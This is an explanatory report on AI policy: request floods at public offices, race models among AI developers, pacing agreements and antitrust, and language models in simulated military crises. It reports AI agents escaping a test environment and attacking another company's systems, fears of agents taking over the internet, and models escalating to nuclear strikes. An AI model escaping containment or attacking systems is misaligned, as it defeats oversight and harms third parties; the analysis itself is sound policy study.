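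Whether more requests are worth having also depends on what people are asking for. If AI helps someone appeal successfully against a wrongly refused benefit, that person gets money the state owed them. Job applications are different because the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and each sends ten applications, so each employer receives 100 on average. If AI lets everyone apply for every job, each employer receives 1,000 and no more people find work. But an applicant who still sends only ten is less likely to get a job than the others. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, although the extra applications may help some people find a job that suits them better. Employers can also ignore most applications, whereas a public office usually has to deal with every valid request.

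### Fees, checks, limits and screening

A fee makes people consider the burden they put on others, as a toll does on a road. Court fees in England range from £35 for the smallest claims to £10,000 for the largest, and The National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* calls them an effective filter that ordinary complaints lack. But a flat fee deters a poor person with a good case more easily than a rich person with a bad one. A deposit refunded to people who win is fairer. If the deposit is £20, someone with a 90% chance of winning expects to lose £2, compared with £18 for someone with a 10% chance. People still need the £20 up front, so the poorest may need an exemption.

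The Financial Ombudsman Service applies a similar idea to professional representatives, who pay £260 for each case that the financial firm wins. Total complaints fell from nearly 306,000 in 2024/25 to around 210,000 the next year, but according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS final plans and budget for 2026/27* (2026), this was partly due to fewer disputes about car loan commissions. The fee does not deter complaints from people who use a chatbot instead of a representative.

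Identity checks are effective against invented objectors. Murray, in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist*, describes a property company's chief executive who pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to a London nightclub from fictitious neighbours. But checks would not stop a real person from filing a hundred objections. They also take every honest objector some time and may deter people who fear a powerful neighbour or landlord. Shared standards for proving whom an AI agent acts for could make the checks less of a nuisance.

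Limits can target the heaviest users. The Scottish commissioner can now investigate just five of a person's appeals at a time and hold back the rest, but had not used this power by June. It would burden only a few people, though they might include journalists and campaigners with many valid appeals. Some councils are considering word limits or asking residents to explain their problem aloud. Word limits would save staff time without turning anyone away, but people with complicated cases would find them hardest to meet. Speaking may be easier than writing for some residents and much harder for others.

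Public offices can already refuse some requests, but British central government rarely refuses them as abusive. In the first quarter of 2026, it refused 158 of 20,592 information requests as vexatious and 50 as repeated, about 1% in total. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* states that using AI does not in itself make a request invalid, but that public bodies can consider refusing a high volume of related requests that a group sends as part of a campaign. A stricter policy would save time, but it would force staff to judge people's motives, and people wrongly refused would have to appeal.

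AI screening lets an office handle more submissions but doesn't reduce the number it receives. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) reports a trial at the planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire in which the PlanAI tool summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a later pilot in which planning officers still needed to check the results, so the total time saved is smaller. Taxpayers pay for the tool, and residents are harmed if a summary leaves out an unusual but important point.

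Faster replies may also invite more letters. A lawyer who advises public bodies told Peters that some complaints already turn into an endless back-and-forth, and the head of the council lawyers' association doubts that using AI to respond works. But an official at a London innovation body thinks councils' costs need not rise if councils also use AI agents to reduce their paperwork. The outcome depends on whether AI helps staff settle cases sooner or only speeds up each reply.

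Councils and AI developers could prevent some unnecessary work before anyone files a comment or complaint. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* offers councils website text, meant for both AI systems and people, with advice on using AI to comment on plans. Better referrals would also help the EU watchdogs, since a complaint to the wrong office wastes the complainant's time as well as the staff's. Because so many people use the same few chatbots, a developer that corrected one mistaken referral could spare an office thousands of complaints, with little harm to anyone with a valid one.

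## The race among AI developers and the attempts to slow it

An AI developer loses little by correcting a chatbot's mistaken referrals, but it may lose its lead over rivals by running a long safety test. This risk matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. In September 2026, the heads of several of these companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. Within a week, customers sued the companies for collusion.

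### A race that the fastest team wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of such a race, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Its rules are:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first.
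4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety makes no difference.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility towards rivals. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When *µ* is large, a team gains little by cutting precautions because skill mostly decides the race, but even a weak team can win by being reckless if *µ* is small.

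Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that all start with the same safety level. Each then wins with probability 1 ÷ *n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x* ÷ *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely whenever the team wins, which costs it *x* ÷ *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

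*s* × *e* ÷ *µ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

Suppose two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 both start at full safety. A team that cuts its safety to 0.99 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, a gain of about 0.01. It also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases in which it wins, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has a 25% chance of success. Each would have had a 50% chance if both had stayed at full safety, so the result resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

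### Hostility, more teams and information

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the result for three levels of information. The risk formulas in this table apply when *µ* is small, and the risk is lower when *µ* is larger.

| What teams know | The winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *µ* ÷ *en* | 1 − *µ* ÷ *en* |
| Their own capability | *c* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ* ÷ ((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) |
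| Every team's capability | lead over the second team ÷ *e* | 1 − *µ* ÷ (*e*(*n* + 1)) |

With *µ* = 1, the model gives these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | They know their own capability | They know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

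Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, because a team that can accept a rival's success has less reason to take chances. Adding teams usually raises the risk. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, each of five teams is less likely to win than each of two, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous. If all capabilities are known, a larger field tends to put the second team closer behind the leader.

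As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leader bases its precautions on the size of its lead over the second team. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader sets its safety at 0.3, because the second team could then catch up only by abandoning all precautions, which would make winning worthless. A leader that is barely ahead therefore takes almost no precautions.

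### Slowing alone, by agreement or by law

A developer can slow down on its own, agree with its rivals to slow down together, or be subject to a law that slows them all. Extending the example of two hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities shows how much the results of these options differ. In this example, a team slows down by taking full precautions.

| | Team A succeeds | Team B succeeds | Disaster |
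|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team slows down | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A slows down and B doesn't notice | 12.5% | 44% | 44% |
| A slows down and B adjusts | 33% | 54% | 12% |
| Both slow down | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If A slows down in secret, it halves its own chance of winning and barely reduces the danger. If B can see that A has committed to slowing down, B raises its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it is now likely to win and so has more to lose from a disaster. A also does better than if neither had slowed down. But A must be unable to reverse its decision, because it would gain by cutting its precautions again once B had become more careful.

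An agreement to take full precautions would remove the danger in this example, but each team could raise its chance of success from 50% to 54% by breaking it, so the teams need a way to check on each other. A law can add a penalty and bind a team that refuses to sign the agreement, but it takes time to pass and does not bind teams in other countries.

Developers have reserved the right to relax their safety requirements if rivals act recklessly. OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's safety policy at the time had a similar clause. One more dangerous system may add little risk when another is already available,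 but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all.

### What critics of the model reject

Teams in the model choose their level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

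Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both advance only as fast as safety does, and the firms discount future profits at 25% a year. Racing also brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. As multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the two paths are worth:

racing = 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.20 + yearly risk)

keeping pace with safety = 1 ÷ (0.25 − 0.10) = 6.7

Racing is worth 10 when the risk is 5% a year, so both firms prefer to race, but it is worth only 5 when the risk is 15%. The firms are jointly better off with restraint once the risk exceeds 10% a year.

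Fudenberg and Koh found that firms race when the risk of catastrophe is low and hold back when it is high, even without government intervention. At intermediate risks, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. This is a coordination game, so a credible public commitment to hold back could be enough to get both firms to do so. But the firms in the basic model care only about their own profits. Because the public also suffers in a disaster, it would want them to slow down at much lower risks. In the paper's example, a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe would not persuade either firm to slow down.

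Fudenberg and Koh also differ from the older model on whether firms should know about each other's progress. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a large lead before its rival responds. In the older model, nobody can respond, so knowing that a rival is close only tempts a team to cut precautions. Frontier developers make decisions over years, so the newer model fits them better on this point, which is a reason for them to be open about what they have built.

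Other critics question the payoffs of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They argue that getting there first may bring smaller benefits than supporters of racing think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, slowing down can be in a developer's own interest. That depends on how much a winner could gain and how likely a disaster is, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

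The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. In an online discussion of the paper, *ai arms race*, a commenter objected that an AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world. A developer whose agents delete customers' files will lose business, so competition encourages protection against harm that customers notice. Competition gives developers less reason to guard against dangers that appear only in rare conditions or affect people who are not customers.

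Who bears the risk also matters. In the model from *To regulate or not* (2019), developers compete over many rounds, and those that skip precautions save money and move faster but bear the risk themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which the risk was also private. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and unsafe choices built up a personal risk of at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that unsafe choices came partly from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as appetite for risk. This supports the idea that a close race encourages recklessness even in people who bear the risk themselves. But participants might have behaved differently if their choices could have harmed everyone.

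### When AI does the research

Frontier developers increasingly delegate AI research itself to AI, which can speed up the race and change who is ahead. Suppose two developers each gain one unit of capability a month and one is three months ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to double the leader's speed, and the follower reaches the same point three months later. By then the capability gap has grown from three units to six, although the follower is still three months behind.

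A wider gap between the leader and the follower could make the race safer if the leader used it to take more care, but it could also make the follower more desperate. Faster progress leaves less time to test each system before the next one arrives, unless AI speeds up safety research just as much. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, so an AI that helped more with safety than with capability would reduce the danger.

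The evidence on how much AI speeds up development differs between companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* in November 2026. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

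In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's report and METR's estimate may both be right, since the companies may use AI differently and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. DeepMind's position became less clear in late November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

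Rivals find it hard to see how much research a developer delegates to AI, because the developer can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing anything. An agreement that covered only public releases would therefore miss much of the race.

### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the incident and AI's growing role in AI research as two reasons to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

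Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 they could learn a great deal, and he argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

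1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step, letting evaluators in, whatever others did. As Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out, he did not promise that the company would slow down alone. Giving evaluators access makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development by itself. Infobae also reported that he compared a possible speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles.

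The other chief executives answered the same day. According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported closer coordination on safety. None of these short replies included a limit on training or a date for a slowdown. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan.

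Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for new legislation or an antitrust exemption. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how both statements soon became evidence in court.

### The customers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against such joint limits.

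The plaintiffs want the court to forbid agreements on the speed of development, computing power, training or release dates. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object if a company slows down by itself, according to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). In CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

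Their evidence is almost entirely public statements and press reports. Stan reports that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his remark that some safety talks would need a waiver, which they take as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk.

This may not be enough to prove an agreement. Rivals can lawfully make similar decisions independently, and an executive can support slowing down in general without accepting a particular limit. Lehane's statement may be more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms that the companies worked together, but joint safety work need not include a promise to slow down. Damages would also be hard to calculate. The proposed class covers people who bought subscriptions from 12 September onward, so a court would have to estimate how much better their chatbots would have become without the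 alleged deal.

### Why an agreement on pace can be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't cover a developer that decides alone to delay its model, but if two developers promise each other a delay, a court could treat that agreement as a limit on output. Cartels usually restrict output by producing fewer goods, but agreements to offer worse products or to improve products more slowly also harm customers.

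The outcome of an antitrust case over an agreement to slow AI development will probably depend on which legal test the court applies. The law firm Holland & Knight describes two tests in *AI Pacing Agreements*. Some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare restrictions on output, are illegal "per se", so a court does not weigh their benefits. Under the "rule of reason", a court compares the benefits of a genuine collaboration with the harm to competition. Holland & Knight thinks a promise to slow down together looks much worse than a joint investment in safety research that leaves each company free to set its own timetable.

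A good safety argument may not protect an agreement among AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers could reply that they want to limit a specific danger rather than competition in general. This argument would be stronger if the limits applied only to models that failed a safety test than if they covered every new product.

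Existing law already allows AI companies to share warnings about attacks, report incidents and test each other's models for weaknesses, provided they do not use the contact to exchange business plans. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a joint venture face actual instead of triple damages. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for agreements on the pace of development. But Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

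Antitrust officials were sceptical of an exemption. According to Mondaq, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department was considering new guidance. Woodward pointed to a 2014 statement in which both agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.

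That statement covered technical information such as signs of an attack, but not training budgets or release dates, so it is a better model for sharing warnings than for setting a common pace of development. Guidance also protects companies less than an exemption would. Companies learn from it what the agencies intend to enforce, but private plaintiffs can still sue, as the four subscribers did. A developer can request a letter from the Justice Department about a specific plan, though the letter would not bind a court in a private case either.

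Part of the uncertainty predates the debate over pacing. According to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by the summer.

Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Developers allowed only to discuss dangerous capabilities would still each choose their own pace, whereas letting them agree on a pace would remove an important form of competition. Only Congress can create a new exemption of either kind. If Congress instead limited the pace of development itself, each developer would be obeying a law rather than a deal with its rivals,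 which would largely avoid the antitrust problem.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control they promised:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems.
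2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives the reports.

The layers could catch different failures. If a monitoring program missed an escaped agent, for example, the internal team might find the fault. If managers ignored the team, the outside auditor could tell the board. But all four layers depend on people the company appoints or pays, and the accord does not require the company to stop training if they find a danger.

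The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, although the signatories called it "morally binding" and accepted that parts of it might later become law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not name a common auditor or prescribe a test method, so two companies could pass very different checks. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could reduce these differences. In early December, Reuters reported that they had until the end of the month to set up their internal teams and hire auditors.

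The accord makes each company responsible for its own technology and does not limit the pace of development. This avoids most of the legal trouble with a joint slowdown but lets the race continue. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The controls could slow a developer whose model failed a check, but only if the developer chose to delay the model, and its rivals would not have to wait.

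Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He again rejected a complete halt, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believed that developers could build it safely. By then, members of Congress had proposed their own bills.

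Amodei also argued that competition can improve safety. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top" could spread measures that attract staff or customers and take little time. It is less likely to persuade a rival to delay a profitable model for six months. Amodei also acknowledged that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but that staying ahead speeds up the field.

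### Cartels, small firms and China

Critics suspect that the leading developers want protection from competition more than safety. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but also proposes a way to organise safety talks until the government acts.

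The companies have a financial motive to slow down together. According to Townhall, Anthropic lost $10 billion to $15 billion from 2021 to 2025, and OpenAI was on track to lose about $14 billion in 2026. A joint slowdown that let each spend less on training could help both, even if AI posed no danger. This motive does not prove that the danger is invented, and the design of a limit would be better evidence of the companies' aims. Developers that wanted safety could accept a limit that outsiders enforce and that ends once a model passes agreed tests, while a cartel would prefer to keep control of the limit and cover as many products as possible.

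Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator, remains a risk even if Congress sets the limit. Townhall gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airlines in 40 years. Critics also question METR's independence because some of its funders have ties to Anthropic.

Audits and paperwork burden small firms more than large ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a developer with $20 billion but 20% from a startup with $100 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warns that such burdens could put new companies out of business before they can compete. It also quotes Amodei's view that regulation should target all frontier developers in the United States. That would exempt most startups, but not a small company about to catch up, which may be the kind of competitor that benefits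 customers most. The government could reduce the problem by charging audit fees in proportion to revenue.

Townhall would rather rely on product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and costs a harmless startup little. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, similarly argued that existing law covers dangerous and defective products. Liability does not require rivals to agree, but it works poorly for the worst disasters. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no working court to order payment.

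The hardest objection for supporters of pacing is that if only American developers slow down, Chinese developers may catch up and build equally powerful AI with less care. A six-month slowdown would use up a six-month lead. Amodei proposes slowing down only as far as safety requires, seeking an agreement with China and continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips in the meantime. The restrictions may preserve the lead that lets American developers slow down without being overtaken, but they may also make China less willing to negotiate.

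*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy. A secretive rival is harder to reach an agreement with and easier to overestimate. The choice between racing and slowing down therefore depends on whether China would match an American slowdown or use it to catch up, and American developers cannot settle that by agreeing among themselves.

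## Military decisions and rivalry between states

In combat, an army may gain or lose from delegating to AI within seconds, whereas AI developers compete over months. A state that keeps a person in charge of every shot could lose to one that does not, and no regulator has the authority to enforce a limit on both.

### Why waiting for approval can lose a fight

Suppose States A and B each have a missile battery at their shared border. Each battery needs 10 seconds to detect, identify and aim at a target, and an officer then takes 20 seconds to approve the shot. Whichever battery fires first destroys the other. The pressure to delegate builds up as follows:

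1. While both states keep the officer, each battery fires after about 30 seconds, so each state has an even chance of winning a fight.
2. If State A lets its battery fire without approval, it fires after 10 seconds. State B loses its battery while its officer is still looking at the screen.
3. State B expects this and removes its own officer.
4. Both batteries now fire after 10 seconds. Each state has an even chance again, but nobody checks the targets.

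Suppose also that each battery mistakes something harmless, such as an airliner, for an attack once a year, and that an officer catches nine in ten of these mistakes. The two batteries together then fire by mistake about once in five years, compared with twice a year without officers. If the states fear losing a fight more than they fear these accidents, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by removing its officer although both would prefer that neither did.

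The dilemma depends on how much damage a first strike can do. If State B spreads its missiles over 20 hidden sites and a surprise attack can destroy only one of them, State B can wait for approval and still respond. A state can therefore rely on forces that survive an attack instead of on speed, and it can build them without trusting its rival.

Armies want to act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that armies in general hope to identify and strike targets more quickly and accurately. Neither report shows how often an army has lost a battle because it waited for approval.

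### How two fast systems can escalate

Suppose State A's battery fires at a false alarm and State B's system responds with 1.5 times as much force. If the two systems keep escalating at that rate every 10 seconds, the tenth response comes after 100 seconds and is about 58 times as strong as the first shot. If ministers had to approve each response and took ten minutes each time, the same ten steps would take 100 minutes, which would give State A time to call State B and explain the mistake.

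Speed alone does not cause a spiral. If each system responded to an attack with 80% as much force, the tenth response would be about a tenth as strong as the first attack. But the fighting may still escalate if only one system is restrained. If State A's responses are 80% as strong as the attacks they answer and State B's are 1.5 times as strong, the force used grows by 20% with every pair of responses. Because armies keep such settings secret, each state may have tested its own system thoroughly and still not know what the two will do together.

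This danger remains mostly theoretical. Liao told VOA that experts still have too few detailed scenarios of how an AI system's mistake might start, worsen or prolong a war.

### Targets, battle plans and nuclear weapons

The pressure to take people out of decisions is greatest in target selection, where seconds can matter. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. According to A News, the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses the target. Public information often does not reveal how much people were involved in a particular attack.

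Battle planning usually leaves more time. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of a US staff officer who gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer and the commander can both reject the model's suggestions, but the main danger is that they stop checking them. Liao warned that, under wartime pressure, commanders could start relying on machine recommendations unless clear limits define which decisions people must make. Elbaum and Panter also point out that speed can be a weakness in a crisis, because leaders may need to slow events down and consider how the other side sees them.

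A state has even less reason to automate nuclear launch decisions if some of its weapons, such as those on submarines, would survive a first strike. But an automatic launch system could make its threats more believable, much like Schelling's agent whose instructions nobody can change. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental research suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because such systems reduce human control. If both sides automated their launch decisions for this reason, neither could back down after a false alarm.

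All nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will remain in control of decisions to use these weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). They have not agreed on a broader rule. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The resolution covers warning and communications systems as well as the decision to fire. This matters because a leader who makes the final decision may still depend on an AI system's assessment of whether an attack is under way.

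### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they advise or play states in a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight AI agents each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. All eight agents in each simulation were based on the same model, and they could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

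All five models escalated at first, and none reliably de-escalated later. They also tended to build up their armed forces, even though disarmament was an option. The table shows how often they chose nuclear attacks in the scenario that began without a conflict.

| Model | Nuclear share of all actions | Nuclear actions per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.20% | 0.4 |
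| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 7.08% | 20.4 |

With eight countries acting every day, a rate of 0.21% amounted to more than one nuclear action every two simulated weeks. Rivera and colleagues called their study a proof of concept, and all of these models are now old.

In 2025, Elbaum and Panter repeated the peaceful scenario with a small open model and made changes that any user could make. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero cut average escalation by 48%. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut escalation by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the more restrained countries achieved their aims. A government that expects to lose territory through restraint may not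 give such an instruction.

Newer models escalated readily in a more competitive game. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they would do, then chose their real actions without seeing the other's choice. In 95% of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes with smaller weapons. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two a random accident turned a lesser move by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

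The game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended. These accidents resembled the false alarm at the border and happened at least once in 86% of games. Threats rarely calmed the situation, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

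GPT-5.2 escalated much more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical nuclear level 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it always reached that level and won 75% of its games. A model that looks restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently when it is about to lose.

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler test but collected far more responses, about 380,000, by giving eight models 151 scenarios with different countries in the deciding role. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatening to use them between 8% and 22% of the time. Use and threats together made up 31% of responses when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect the countries' actual military doctrines.

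The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, its five recommendations included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asks only once could easily mistake a chance answer for one the model would give consistently.

The language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power facing a country that could not retaliate. Five recommended launching in most or nearly all cases, whatever the language. In a scenario where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching 93% of the time in English and 17% in Japanese. Two allies could get conflicting advice from the same model simply because their staff work in different languages.

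### How realistic the simulations are

Payne counted games, in which each side made about 16 decisions on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. This difference could explain part of the apparent contradiction between their results. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in nearly half of games of that length. Payne's figure of 95% may also overstate actual use, because it includes every move above a certain level, including threats of all-out nuclear attack.

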